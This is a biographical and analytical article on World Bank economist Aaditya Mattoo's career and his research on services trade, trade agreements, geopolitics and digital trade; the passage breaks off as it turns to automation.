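# Aaditya Mattoo: trade economist and former World Bank Chief Economist for East Asia and Pacific

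## What posts has Aaditya Mattoo held?

Aaditya Mattoo is an Indian economist who directs the Development Research Group, the World Bank's research department in Washington. The Bank lends to developing countries and advises them on policy. Mattoo has worked mostly on international trade in services, such as transport, finance, telecoms and professional work, and on the agreements that govern it. He was the Bank's Chief Economist for East Asia and Pacific from 2019 until sometime between October 2025 and April 2026. His book on robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs dates from his time in that post.

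### Oxford, Cambridge and Sussex

The World Bank's 2025 *Curriculum Vitae* for Mattoo is the fullest record of his career. He took an M.Phil in economics at St Edmund Hall, Oxford, in 1985, with a thesis on how agriculture and industry interact in a developing country. He took his Ph.D. at King's College, Cambridge, in 1990, with a thesis titled *Imperfectly Competitive Markets and State Policy*. A market is imperfectly competitive when some firms are large enough to influence the price, and the policy question is what a government should do about that.

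This was industrial economics more than trade, but it was good preparation for work on services. A few firms often dominate telecoms, shipping or banking, and a government that opens such a market to foreigners may only replace a local monopolist with a foreign one. Mattoo continued to write about competition policy after his doctorate, including in a 2001 article in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* on whether having no competition policy can be better than having some.

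Mattoo taught briefly, first supervising undergraduates at Churchill College, Cambridge, in 1988–89 and then lecturing at the University of Sussex in 1990–91. At Sussex he taught trade theory and industrial economics and supervised postgraduates in development and international economics.

### Geneva: the GATT and the WTO

In 1991 Mattoo moved to Geneva to join the staff of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty on trade in goods that 23 governments signed in 1947. Members promised to keep their tariffs below certain ceilings and, with some exceptions, to charge every other member the same rate. They lowered the ceilings in successive rounds of talks. The treaty had a secretariat but no full international organisation behind it until the round that ended in 1994 led to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO opened on 1 January 1995. It took over the GATT's rules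 and staff and also administered new treaties on services and intellectual property.

Mattoo's first job was in the division that reviews members' trade policies, where he wrote reports on selected countries' trade measures and how their governments decided on them. In 1992 he moved to the economic research unit, where he worked on the annual report and wrote background papers for the committee on balance of payments, which examines countries that restrict imports to protect their foreign reserves. He also helped dispute panels with research. The CV lists his employer from 1992 as the WTO, but the WTO did not exist until 1995, so he worked for the GATT until the end of 1994.

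The post that set the direction of his later work came in 1994, when he became Economic Counsellor in the Trade in Services Division. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO treaty that has governed services trade since 1995, was then brand new. It needed a different design from the GATT, because a tariff is of little use against a foreign bank or lawyer. Governments keep foreign services out by refusing licences, capping foreign ownership or denying visas. The GATS sorts services trade into four "modes of supply", according to who or what crosses the border:

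1. Cross-border supply, where only the service crosses: an architect in India emails drawings to a client in Kenya.
2. Consumption abroad, where the customer travels: a patient from Oman has an operation in Thailand.
3. Commercial presence, where the supplier sets up in the customer's country: a French bank opens a branch in Viet Nam.
4. Presence of natural persons, where an individual goes abroad for a time to do the work: an Indian firm sends a software engineer to Chicago for six months to install a client's system.

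Each government writes a schedule of commitments. For each sector it chooses to list, it states, mode by mode, the limits it keeps on market access (such as a cap on the number of banks) and on national treatment, the duty to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. A country can therefore welcome investment by foreign banks but refuse entry to foreign bankers who want to work there. The market access and national treatment duties don't apply to sectors left off the schedule. In all sectors, listed or not, members must treat services from all other members alike, apart from exemptions they have claimed. Nearly everything Mattoo later wrote on the subject uses the distinction between modes.

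Mattoo worked on several matters left open in the GATS. He was secretary to the Working Party on GATS Rules, and his CV lists responsibility for negotiations on three subjects. WTO members do the negotiating, while secretariat officials organise the meetings, prepare papers and advise delegations.

One subject was emergency safeguards. Under the GATT, a country may temporarily limit imports if a sudden surge injures its own producers, and some members wanted the same option for services. It is hard to say how that would work in practice when, for example, the "import" is a foreign bank that has already built branches in the country and can't be stopped at the border. The safeguards talks ran past their first deadline and several later ones. Another subject was government procurement, because the GATS exempts what governments buy for their own use from its main market-opening duties. The last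 was maritime transport, on which members had failed to agree by 1994 and suspended their talks in 1996 without a deal.

He also led a team that built a database of countries' commitments and worked on better statistics and classifications for services. The schedules listing these commitments are legal texts that are nearly impossible to compare across countries until they are coded in a common form. Even then, a commitment only limits how restrictive a government's policy can be, and the actual policy may be much more open. Mattoo later studied this gap between commitments and actual policy at the World Bank, using data on the policies in force.

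Some of his published work from these years was closely related to his job, including a 1996 article on the economics of the WTO's procurement agreement and a 1997 article on national treatment in the GATS. In 1998 he co-wrote a WTO study of electronic commerce, an early sign of his later interest in digital issues. He had also begun to write with Arvind Subramanian, an economist who later became chief economic adviser to the Indian government and co-wrote many of Mattoo's papers on trade and climate policy.

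### Research at the World Bank

Mattoo left for the World Bank in 1999. The World Economic Forum's *Aaditya Mattoo*, an older biography, gives the same date. He joined the Development Research Group, which he now directs. Its economists publish working papers and journal articles, as university economists do, but they also advise the Bank's lending staff and borrowing governments. In a recent example from a World Bank page, Carolina Lopez of the group developed a method that uses AI to reduce school principals' paperwork with Ezequiel Molina, who works on education in the Bank's Latin America region.

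The department belongs to the Development Economics Vice-Presidency, which produces research and data for the whole Bank. The head of the vice-presidency is also Chief Economist of the World Bank Group. Michael Kremer, whose appointment the World Bank (2026) announced in September, has held both posts since 1 October 2026. He shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for using randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty measures work. The Group's Chief Economist ranks above the regional chief economists. The titles are similar, but Mattoo has never held the Group post.

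For the first eleven years Mattoo ran a large project on services trade, which drew substantial research grants and employed several staff. He was a Senior Economist shared with the World Bank Institute, then the Bank's training arm, until July 2002, and a Lead Economist after that. Mattoo and colleagues studied trade policy and the workings of the WTO, advised governments, and trained officials in developing countries to make trade policy and negotiate for themselves. The handbooks he co-edited, *Development, Trade and the WTO* in 2002 and one on services trade in 2008, fit with this work, as do books on the services sectors of India (2004) and Zambia (2007).

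The move left Mattoo freer to advocate policies in print, because secretariat officials have to be neutral between WTO members. Within a year of leaving Geneva, he published an article urging developing countries to take a "pro-active role" in the next GATS negotiations, and his later articles included his own proposals.

From 2010 to 2019 he was Research Manager for Trade and Integration, in charge of ten researchers and support staff. The job covered trade in goods, foreign investment and migration as well as services. He now had to recruit and mentor researchers, represent the team inside and outside the Bank, and make its findings usable in country programmes. He kept publishing steadily, nearly always with co-authors, on subjects including China's exchange rate and migration between Indian states.

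Mattoo's last research post was temporary and overlapped with his job as manager. In 2018–19 he directed the *World Development Report 2020* with Pol Antràs, a trade economist at Harvard, and Caroline Freund. The *World Development Report* is the Bank's best-known research publication, and each edition has a single theme and its own leadership. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Team Members* (2026), for example, lists Gaurav Nayyar, another former WTO economist, as director of the current edition. The 2020 theme was global value chains, in which firms carry out different stages of producing a good or service in different countries. One question for the team was whether new technologies would help or harm poor countries that depend on these chains.

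### Chief economist for East Asia and Pacific

In 2019 Mattoo left the research department to become Chief Economist for East Asia and Pacific, one of the regions by which the Bank organises its lending. The region includes China, the developing economies of Southeast Asia, Mongolia and the Pacific islands.

Unlike a researcher, who can spend years on one problem and has to satisfy journal referees, a regional chief economist quickly needs a view on whatever the region's governments face at the moment, and has to present it to ministers, journalists and the colleagues who design loans. The World Bank's *Office of the Chief Economist, East Asia and Pacific* describes the office's work as economic analysis, guidance on the region's priorities, and speaking for the region on economic issues. Mattoo's CV also mentions working with the departments that handle individual countries and building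 ties with universities and think tanks in the region.

The office publishes the *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update* every April and October, with growth forecasts and at least one chapter on a topical question. The October 2025 edition put the region's growth for that year at 4.8 percent, and by April 2026 the figure for 2025 was 5.0 percent. The office also produces longer studies. Mattoo is credited on books about teachers and basic education (2023), green technologies (2025), and productivity and technology in firms (2025), as well as on *Future Jobs* (2025), which covers robots, AI and digital platforms. He wrote about Covid testing during the pandemic, and he continued to publish trade papers on tariffs, supply chains and the rivalry between the United States and China.

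Mattoo's regional post makes it harder to tell what he himself thinks. He was a spokesman, so his remarks in press releases also served the World Bank. The regional reports are written by teams and carry a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its board or its member governments, as in the Bank's *Industrial Policy in the Digital Age* (2026), the April 2026 update. A sentence in such a report is therefore neither official Bank policy nor a personal statement by Mattoo. His signed articles and direct quotations are better evidence of his own opinions.

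### The change of post in 2025–26

Mattoo went from East Asia and Pacific Chief Economist to World Bank Group Director of Research between 7 October 2025 and 8 April 2026. On the first date, the World Bank (2025) still quoted him as regional chief economist in its release on that month's regional forecasts. On the second, the World Bank (2026) called him "World Bank Group Director of Research" in its release on the next set of forecasts. An undated staff profile, the World Bank's *Aaditya Mattoo*, gives his title as "Director, Development Research Group" and describes the regional post as a former one. The two new titles almost certainly refer to the same job, since the Development Research Group is the Bank's research department.

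The Bank does not seem to have published the exact date Mattoo started his new post. It issued a press release with a starting date for Kremer but appears not to have done the same for Mattoo, whose post is less senior. Some of its pages are also out of date, including the CV, which still lists the regional job as current, with a 2019 start and no end date. The April 2026 release is slightly odd because Mattoo comments in it, under his new title, on a report from his old office. He may have overseen much of the work before he moved, though that is a guess.

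The Bank has not clearly named a successor. The most likely one is Franziska Ohnsorge, previously its Chief Economist for South Asia. The English version of the World Bank's *Franziska Ohnsorge* profile now lists her as Chief Economist for Asia, responsible for research on both South Asia and East Asia and Pacific. This suggests that the Bank has combined her old job with Mattoo's. But the profile gives no starting date and does not mention Mattoo, and the Spanish version still lists her in the South Asia post.

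The East Asia and Pacific office continued after the change, publishing another update in October 2026. For a November event on that report, the World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Better Jobs in East Asia and Pacific* (2026) listed Omar Arias, who co-wrote *Future Jobs* with Mattoo, as the region's Deputy Chief Economist.

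## What did Mattoo's research on services trade and trade agreements find?

Most of Mattoo's research is on services trade and trade agreements. The World Bank's list of his publications also includes work on migration, such as a 2008 article on educated immigrants in the US labour market, and on climate policy, such as *Greenprint*, a 2013 book with Arvind Subramanian. In their work on services, he and his co-authors first had to find a way to measure trade barriers.

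### Measuring barriers that are not tariffs

The barriers to services trade are in laws and licensing rules instead of tariffs, so researchers have to read the rules and judge how restrictive they are. *Policy Barriers to International Trade in Services* (Borchert, Gootiiz and Mattoo, 2014) describes a database of these judgments for 103 countries. It covers telecoms, finance, transport, retail and professional services (Borchert, Gootiiz and Mattoo, 2012, *Guide to the Services Trade Restrictions Database*).

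The researchers turned the rules into a services trade restrictiveness index, which gives a fully open market a score of 0, one with minor restrictions 25, one with major restrictions 50, a nearly closed one 75, and a closed one 100. They scored each sector separately for each GATS mode of supply that matters in it, then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more important modes and sectors. A country that lets foreign banks open branches freely but forbids its residents to borrow from banks abroad would get two very different scores for banking, and the weights would determine the sector's overall score.

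Few markets were completely closed, and public monopolies had become rare. The remaining barriers were mostly limits on entry, ownership and operations. Some of the poorest countries had very few restrictions, while several fast-growing Asian economies and the Gulf oil states had many. Professional services and transport were among the most protected sectors in rich and poor countries alike. Borchert and colleagues also found that countries' commitments in trade agreements often do not reflect their actual policies, so a negotiator can win a new commitment that changes nothing in the other country's market.

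An index like this misses a good deal. A regulator can leave a foreign firm's licence application unanswered for two years under a law that looks open, and a poor country may score as open partly because it has hardly any rules. The scale also treats the step from 25 to 50 as equal to the step from 50 to 75, though the two may cost foreign firms very different amounts. *Regulatory barriers to trade in services* (2020) describes a different index, which covers only 46 countries but 22 sectors, and counts licensing, opaque procedures and competition policy as well as explicit discrimination. Mattoo's team later worked with the WTO on a new database, which Borchert, Magdeleine and colleagues (2020) used in *The Evolution of Services Trade Policy Since the Great Recession* to study how policies had changed.

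### How better services help manufacturers

A Czech factory can import a lathe from Germany, but it depends on local firms for its phone lines, haulage and most of its banking. If those services are slow or unreliable, the factory wastes time and money however good its machines are. Opening the services sector to competitors may introduce services that did not exist locally, extend existing ones to small or remote firms, and make services more reliable. In each case manufacturers benefit, although the reform does not apply to them directly.

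Arnold, Javorcik and Mattoo, in *Does Services Liberalization Benefit Manufacturing Firms?*, looked for this effect in the Czech Republic, in a study that the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2011. They had accounts for about 10,000 companies from 1998 to 2003, when the country was opening its services sectors in order to join the European Union. By 2001, foreign-controlled banks held 90 percent of banking assets. The study measured each domestic manufacturer's total factor productivity, which is the output it achieves beyond what its labour, capital and purchased inputs would predict. It then related productivity to how open the relevant services were the year before, using this measure for each manufacturing industry:

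*exposure to services reform = sum over all services of (share of the industry's inputs bought from that service × openness of that service)*

Suppose the foreign share of telecoms sales rises by 40 percentage points. Exposure then rises by 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 for an industry that spends 5 percent of its input budget on telecoms, and by 0.008 for one that spends 2 percent. If services reform raises productivity, it should do so more in the first industry.

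A one-standard-deviation increase in foreign presence in services (a standard deviation measures how widely values are spread) was associated with 7.7 percent higher productivity among the manufacturers that used those services. Javorcik (2013), in slides published by the European Central Bank, gave a lower figure, 5.9 percent. Privatisation was also associated with higher productivity when tested alone, but when the researchers tested it together with foreign presence and market concentration, only foreign presence remained statistically significant. Concentration, measured as the market share of the four largest providers, showed no clear effect in either test. This is a little surprising given Mattoo's early interest in markets dominated by a few firms.

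The 7.7 percent is probably too high. Productivity estimates based on sales can reflect pricing power as well as efficiency, since a firm that raises its profit margin seems to produce more from the same inputs. When Arnold and colleagues allowed for changes in margins, the effect for manufacturing as a whole fell to about a quarter of its original size, or roughly 2 percent. They report this in a footnote, but it matters a lot for predicting the gains from a reform.

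The researchers tried to separate cause from effect by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed advantage, such as a good location. The EU's close supervision of Czech reforms also makes it less likely that successful manufacturers had lobbied for them. As a further check, the researchers used reforms in Slovakia and Hungary to predict foreign entry into Czech services, reasoning that Czech lobbying could not have driven policy in those countries. The link with productivity still held. But all three countries were preparing to join the EU at the same time, and accession changed much more than services. If the other changes favoured industries that buy a lot of services, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to services reform. They acknowledge that their check reduces the problem without removing it.

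They also studied how foreign ownership affected the services firms themselves, by matching 81 Czech services firms that foreigners bought with similar firms in the same sector that stayed Czech-owned. By the third year under foreign ownership, output per worker had grown 43.6 percent more in the acquired firms, with no significant difference in capital per worker. The estimate is imprecise, as expected with so few pairs, but it supports the first step in the argument, that foreign entry improves services. The study's banking examples also support this, such as an American-owned bank that decided on small-business loans within two days.

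### The evidence from India

India is in some ways a harder test, because no outside body supervised its reforms as closely as the EU supervised the Czech ones. In *Services Reform and Manufacturing Performance* (2016), Arnold, Javorcik, Mattoo and Molly Lipscomb followed about 4,000 Indian firms from 1993 to 2005 and found that reforms in banking, telecoms, insurance and transport each raised manufacturers' productivity. India's manufacturing output grew by 5.7 percent a year over that period, according to a VoxEU column on the research. Economists usually credited tariff cuts and the end of industrial licensing, but the team argued that this explanation left out services.

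A one-standard-deviation increase in their overall index of services reform raised productivity by 11.7 percent in Indian-owned firms and 13.2 percent in foreign-owned ones. In Javorcik's slides, which draw on a 2012 version of the paper, the effects for single sectors are 6.6 percent for banking, 8.4 percent for telecoms and 18.8 percent for transport. Adding these figures together would be misleading because the reforms overlapped in time and a standard deviation is a different amount of reform in each sector.

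The Indian result is more open to doubt than the Czech one. India cut tariffs and dismantled industrial licensing in the same years as it reformed services, so the effects are hard to separate. Causation may also run the other way, since growing factories need more banking and haulage, which encourages services firms to expand and governments to reform. *The Link Between Manufacturing Growth and Accelerated Services Growth in India* (2016) reports evidence that manufacturing growth raised output, wages, employment and productivity in services, especially those that manufacturers buy. If both effects are present, a simple correlation between services reform and factory productivity overstates the effect of reform.

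Bas (2013) provides some independent support, finding in *Does Services Liberalization Affect Manufacturing Firms’ Export Performance?* that India's services reforms raised manufacturers' probability of exporting by 6 to 8.5 percent. The agreement is more informative because Bas looked at exports instead of productivity, but the study relies on the same country's reforms, so some of the same rival explanations remain possible. It seems likely that better services helped manufacturers in both countries, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

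### Trade creation, trade diversion and deep agreements

A country can open its markets on its own or through an agreement with chosen partners. The World Bank's *Trade agreements as public goods* notes that Jacob Viner's classic book on customs unions still shapes how economists think about such agreements. Economists have long been wary of them because of Viner's argument that an agreement can divert trade as well as create it. It creates trade when cheaper imports from a partner replace costly domestic production, and diverts trade when it draws buyers away from a cheaper supplier outside the agreement.

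Here is an invented example. A country buys identical shirts from whoever offers the lowest price, and it charges all foreigners the same tariff.

| Supplier | Cost of a shirt | Price with a 50% tariff | Price with a 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Partner | $8.00 | $12.00 | $9.60 |
| Outsider | $7.00 | $10.50 | $8.40 |

With a 50 percent tariff, shoppers buy the home-made shirt at $10. If the country then drops the tariff for the partner alone, they switch to the partner's shirt at $8. This switch, called trade creation, saves the country $2 a shirt. With a 20 percent tariff, shoppers buy the outsider's shirt at $8.40, of which $1.40 goes to the government. If the country then drops the tariff for the partner alone, shoppers switch to the $8 shirt and save 40 cents, but the government loses $1.40. This switch, called trade diversion, leaves the country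 $1 worse off per shirt, which is the difference in cost between the two foreign suppliers.

Viner's argument is about tariffs, but modern agreements often cover investment, competition and intellectual property too. In *Trade Creation and Trade Diversion in Deep Agreements*, published as a journal article in 2022, Mattoo, Mulabdic and Ruta used data on what agreements contain to see whether this changes the result. They found that deep agreements create more trade and divert less than shallow ones. Some provisions even increased trade with countries outside the agreement.

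The likely reason is that many domestic rules are hard to apply to partners alone. A government can charge different tariffs on French and Turkish shirts, but if it sets up a working competition authority to satisfy France, Turkish firms benefit too. However, countries that already trade heavily with each other, or expect to, have more reason to negotiate a deep agreement, and it is difficult to separate this from the agreement's own effect on trade.

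The gains also seem to be uneven. Deep agreements raised total exports in firm-level data from developing countries, but World Commerce Review's *Deep trade agreements and firms' exports* attributes the increase to larger, more productive firms that belong to global value chains. Smaller and less connected firms lost out on average.

### Should regulators cooperate?

Deep trade agreements bring negotiators into areas that domestic regulators normally control. In a 2007 article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, Mattoo, Bernard Hoekman and André Sapir argued for international cooperation between regulators as a way to open services markets.

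In trade talks, countries usually swap concessions, with one lowering its tariff on cars and the other lowering its tariff on wheat. This works badly when the barrier is a rule that also protects bank depositors or hospital patients. A banking supervisor who can't find out whether a foreign bank is sound has a good reason to keep it out, even if the other country offers a concession on wheat. If the bank's home supervisor shares information and agrees on who steps in when the bank gets into trouble, the host country can let it in at less risk. On this view, regulators have to cooperate before countries open their markets, or at least at the same time.

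One objection is that common rules take away some of governments' freedom to fit policy to their own conditions. A poor country that joins a scheme designed by rich ones may take on standards it can't afford to enforce and doesn't much need. Economists also have a theoretical case for "shallow integration", in which governments negotiate over measures at the border and keep wide discretion over domestic policy. A government can then choose its own product standards, for example, as long as it doesn't use them to take back the market access it has promised.

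Mattoo himself recently added to that case in *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026), which found that the same logic holds even between geopolitical rivals. This doesn't quite contradict the 2007 article, because the model deals with tariffs and domestic standards, while services usually have no tariff to negotiate over and the domestic rule is itself the barrier. But the finding does suggest keeping regulatory cooperation to sectors such as banking, where one country's lax supervision can harm another.

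### Trade wars and geopolitical rivalry

Robert Staiger, Mattoo's co-author on that paper, helped develop the standard economic theory of why trade agreements exist. When a large country taxes imports, it buys less, which lowers the price foreign sellers receive, so foreigners bear part of the cost. This tempts every large country to impose high tariffs, but if they all do, they can all end up poorer. An agreement lets them lower tariffs together.

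Mattoo and Staiger first used this theory to explain the trade war that the United States began in 2018. In a 2020 article in *Economic Policy*, they interpreted it as a move from bargaining under agreed rules to bargaining based on power. Their interpretation assumes that each government wants the best for its own country. Many political scientists doubt that great powers behave this way, because a great power may turn down a profitable deal that would help a rival more.

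Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2024), in *Geopolitics and the World Trading System*, built this kind of rivalry into the theory. In their model, a government tries to maximise

*G = W + ρ(W − W\*)*

where W is its own country's welfare, W\* is the rival's, and ρ (rho) is the weight it puts on being ahead. With ρ at zero, this is the standard theory. As ρ rises, a tariff becomes more attractive because it hurts the rival, so without an agreement at least one of the two countries sets a higher tariff than before.

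In the model, rivalry prevents cooperation only if governments care about nothing except the gap between them. Suppose a hypothetical deal would add 10 to one country's welfare and 20 to its rival's. If ρ is 0.5, the first country values the deal at 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 20) = 5 and accepts. If ρ is 2, it values the deal at −10 and refuses. But if the two can divide the total gain of 30 evenly, each gets 15 and neither pulls ahead, so both accept whatever the value of ρ.

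Moving from an old agreement to a new one is difficult. Rivalry changes how each country would fare in a trade war, and so how much it can demand in negotiations. But the old tariffs are still efficient, meaning that no change could benefit both countries, so one of them has to accept a loss under a new deal. WTO talks are not designed for one-sided losses, because they rest on reciprocity, the exchange of equivalent concessions. Mattoo and colleagues see two ways to reach a new agreement. The rivals can let the old one collapse, fight a trade war and then negotiate tariffs down again, which took about 50 years the first time. Or they can move directly to a new deal that openly favours one side.

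A direct deal between two rivals creates a problem for other countries. Under the WTO's equal-treatment rule, the rivals can't use tariffs to shift gains between themselves without affecting other countries. If they ignore the rule, they may leave those countries worse off. In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more from the United States over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The paper cites a simulation by Mattoo, Ruta and others in which the deal raised US real income by 0.9 percent compared with the policies in force when the two countries signed it. It lowered China's real income by 0.38 percent and the rest of the world's by 0.16 percent.

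Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026), in *Trade Cooperation in an Age of Geopolitics*, propose a "geopolitical exemption" from the rules on reciprocity and equal treatment. Rivals could adjust their tariffs on each other as long as the prices at which they trade with third countries did not change. Mattoo and his coauthors concede that this would be technically complex. It would be hard to show that a tariff deal, rather than a bad harvest or a recession, had moved a world price.

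The model has other limits, several of them noted in the paper. Governments in it use only tariffs, so it leaves out export controls on advanced chips, one of the main tools in the rivalry between the United States and China. It also assumes that the two countries had already negotiated efficient tariffs. If they had not, there may still be deals that benefit both, and the usual exchange of concessions could work. A country that fears dependence on its rival so much that it prefers no trade has no reason to negotiate.

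Other economists and lawyers prefer a different solution. In *Geopolitical competition, globalisation and WTO reform*, Hoekman, Mavroidis and Nelson recommend that groups of like-minded countries cooperate, under stronger rules to keep their cooperation compatible with an open trading system. This is easier to start because the rivals don't have to agree, but for the same reason it does less to settle their dispute.

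Any new exemption would need broad support in the WTO, and the largest members disagree widely. The blog post *It’s the End of the World (TO) as We Know it* (2026) compares recent reform plans from China, the EU and the United States. China and the EU both want compulsory third-party rulings in trade disputes. The EU and the United States both want to make equal treatment conditional on the size of a country's trade deficit, a much looser exception than the one Mattoo and his co-authors propose.

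## How did work on digital trade lead to automation and AI?

Mattoo first wrote about the internet in 1998, while he was still a WTO official, and *Future Jobs* came out in 2025. In between, he wrote about duties on digital products, the internet's effect on exporters, privacy rules that stop data crossing borders, and robots. The order doesn't prove that one subject led to the next, and some of the work was part of his job at the time.

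### Is a download a good or a service?

*Electronic Commerce and the Role of the WTO* (Bacchetta, Low and colleagues, 1998), which Mattoo wrote with five others at the WTO secretariat, divided an online purchase into three stages: searching for a product, ordering and paying for it, and taking delivery. A customer can search and pay online for almost anything, including a bicycle or a haircut, but can take delivery online only of products that can be sent as data, such as software or music. The team considered online delivery the internet's most notable contribution to commerce and the most challenging one for policy.

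WTO rules treat goods and services differently. A printed novel is a good covered by the GATT, but the same novel sent as a file could count as a good, a service or something new. National treatment covers all imported goods but only the services sectors a government has listed, so the file may get much less protection than the book. The WTO officials did not choose between these classifications, but they said that policy should avoid distorting people's choices.

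The economist Arvind Panagariya described one such distortion in *E-Commerce, WTO and Developing Countries* (1999), a paper on which Mattoo commented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imported music CD costs $10 and the tariff is $2, so it sells for $12. A local firm downloads the same music duty-free and burns it onto discs for $11 each. The government loses $2 on every disc. Half of that is wasted on the extra cost of copying, and the rest goes to the sellers. But if online delivery costs $4, competition can bring the price down to $4, so buyers save $8 while the government loses $2. Few people in poor countries had a computer in 1999, so the wasteful case was realistic. Streaming has since made online delivery cheaper for most music.

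### How much revenue was at stake?

In May 1998 WTO ministers promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The e-commerce moratorium, as it is known, was temporary, and some governments worried about the revenue they would lose. In *Electronic Commerce, Trade and Tariff Revenue*, Mattoo, Perez-Esteve and Schuknecht (2001) concluded that the loss was unlikely to be significant.

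Two of the three, Schuknecht and Perez-Esteve, had already estimated the potential loss of tariff revenue in *A Quantitative Assessment of Electronic Commerce*. They took an extreme case in which all trade in products such as films, newspapers and video games moved online, and governments lost all the tariffs they had collected on these products in 1996. *Electronic transmissions and international trade*, Andrenelli and López-González's 2019 review of the evidence for the OECD, reports that developing countries would have lost $613.5 million, or 0.9 percent of their customs revenue and 0.13 percent of all government revenue. Developed countries would have lost $233.4 million, or 0.7 percent of customs revenue.

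Digital trade has grown greatly since then, and some later estimates are much higher. In 2019, Rashmi Banga put the loss for developing countries at about $8 billion for 2017. Banga projected how much trade in physical books, films and games would have grown without the internet, and counted the shortfall as digital trade that governments could have taxed. Banga also used the maximum tariffs that countries have committed to at the WTO. With the tariffs they actually charge, the loss falls to about $2.8 billion.

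The lower figure is more believable. Nigeria's ceiling for these products is 80 percent and its average tariff is 12 percent, and Nigerians would buy far fewer foreign films at the higher rate. But the disagreement has continued. *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* (2022) puts the loss for developing and least developed countries at $56 billion over 2017–2020. The OECD's *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium* estimates an average loss of 0.68 percent of customs revenue. So the early conclusion still looks right for most countries, but not for all. Andrenelli and López-González found ten developing countries where the loss might exceed 1.5 percent of government revenue when they used the ceilings, and four when they used actual tariffs.

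### Does banning duties keep digital trade open?

Mattoo was also sceptical of the ban's supporters. In *Trade policies for electronic commerce*, he and Schuknecht (2000) argued that a ban on duties does not guarantee open markets and may push governments towards worse forms of protection. They wanted countries to make more and stronger GATS commitments on cross-border supply instead.

Panagariya, who had seen some of their research in advance, explained why the ban might have no effect. If downloads are services, a government can impose a "customs duty" only by taxing the foreign version more than the domestic one. If it has promised national treatment in that sector, it has already given up the right to do so. If it hasn't, it can charge the higher tax anyway and call it a domestic tax, so the ban changes nothing in either case. The ban would matter a great deal if downloads were goods,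 because it would then fix the tariff at zero on products that already receive national treatment.

A related question is where an online sale takes place. If a Kenyan buys financial advice from a website in London, the sale can be treated as if the advice crossed the border to the customer (cross-border supply) or as if the customer went to London (consumption abroad). Kenya's rules apply in the first case and Britain's in the second. Panagariya thought countries had promised more openness for consumption abroad, so treating online sales that way would open more markets but leave buyers with less protection from their own regulators.

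The moratorium expired in March 2026. Members had renewed it at most of their ministerial conferences, usually about two years apart, with brief lapses after the failed meetings of 1999 and 2003. At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). The US trade office said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that Brazil and Türkiye had blocked a deal among 164 members. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but members still could not agree. The moratorium was still lapsed after the WTO General Council's October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

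Smaller groups have made their own promises. In March, 67 members adopted a plan to apply a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves, including a permanent ban on these duties. Another group, which had 23 members by May, has promised since 8 May not to charge one another the duties. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the October meeting the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of the separate agreement, and the EU defended her.

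The expiry is a partial test of Mattoo's early argument that the ban did little to keep markets open. If he was right, markets should stay about as open without it. Jose does not expect a rush of new duties, partly because they are hard to collect. No member charged such duties during the ban, even though nobody could have enforced it through a WTO dispute.

### The internet and Chinese exporters

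Mattoo next studied how cheaper communication affects trade. The World Bank lists a 2004 article by him on the WTO and outsourcing, and a 2005 article with Carsten Fink and Ileana Cristina Neagu on communication costs. The later study of China used data on individual firms.

*How the Internet Changed Chinese Exports before Ali Baba Came* (Fernandes, Mattoo and colleagues, 2018) explains how internet access can help firms export. A factory that wants to export has to find foreign buyers, learn what they want and answer their questions, and relatively few firms in developing countries manage it. Email and a simple website make each of these tasks cheaper. The study covers 1999 to 2007, before broadband and large e-commerce platforms such as Alibaba became widespread, so it mostly captures the effect of basic access.

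The journal version, *The internet and Chinese exports in the pre-ali baba era* (2019), combines production data from manufacturers with the share of people online in each province. Internet use spread at different speeds across China, so the researchers could examine whether firms' exports responded. They found that the spread of the internet increased exports and improved firms' performance more generally.

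The main worry with this design is that the internet did not reach provinces at random. Coastal provinces had richer residents, better ports and more foreign investors, and China's entry into the WTO in 2001 gave their factories new reasons to export just as they were going online. A comparison of provinces has to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the internet. If the result is right, it is encouraging for poorer countries, because it means they can gain from ordinary connections before they can afford fast ones.

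### When privacy law blocks trade

Firms that do office work for foreign clients often handle personal data. In 1999, Panagariya listed medical records management among the services that companies were buying abroad over the internet. EU law allows a company to send personal data abroad only if the data will remain protected there. An Indian firm that processes claims for a French insurer can therefore lose the contract because of India's privacy rules, even though France has imposed no tariff or quota.

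Mattoo and Joshua Meltzer, a trade lawyer, addressed this problem in a 2018 article, "International Data Flows and Privacy". They also wrote about India and the EU in the *Indian Express* on 31 May 2018, six days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

They rejected two simple remedies. A trade rule that only forbade France to block the data would leave French patients without protection once their records reached India. A single privacy law for every country would ignore good reasons for countries to differ. They proposed a bargain instead, which would work like this in the Indian case:

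1. India accepts a legal duty to protect Europeans' data to the standard that the EU requires, and enforces it against Indian firms that handle the data.
2. In return, the EU promises not to restrict the flow of data to India.
3. Other countries can join on the same terms, so that the deal does not shut out their firms.

India could still choose a different standard for its own citizens' data. The idea resembles Mattoo's 2007 argument for cooperation between regulators, but involves privacy authorities instead of banking supervisors.

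Their model was the Privacy Shield, under which American companies signed up to European-style rules and US authorities enforced them. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could still obtain Europeans' data. The two sides agreed a replacement in 2023, but the ruling showed that a government's promise to regulate its companies is more credible than a promise to restrain its own intelligence agencies.

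### Will robots bring production home?

Automation became central to Mattoo's work with the *World Development Report 2020*, in which his team examined how new technologies would affect global value chains.

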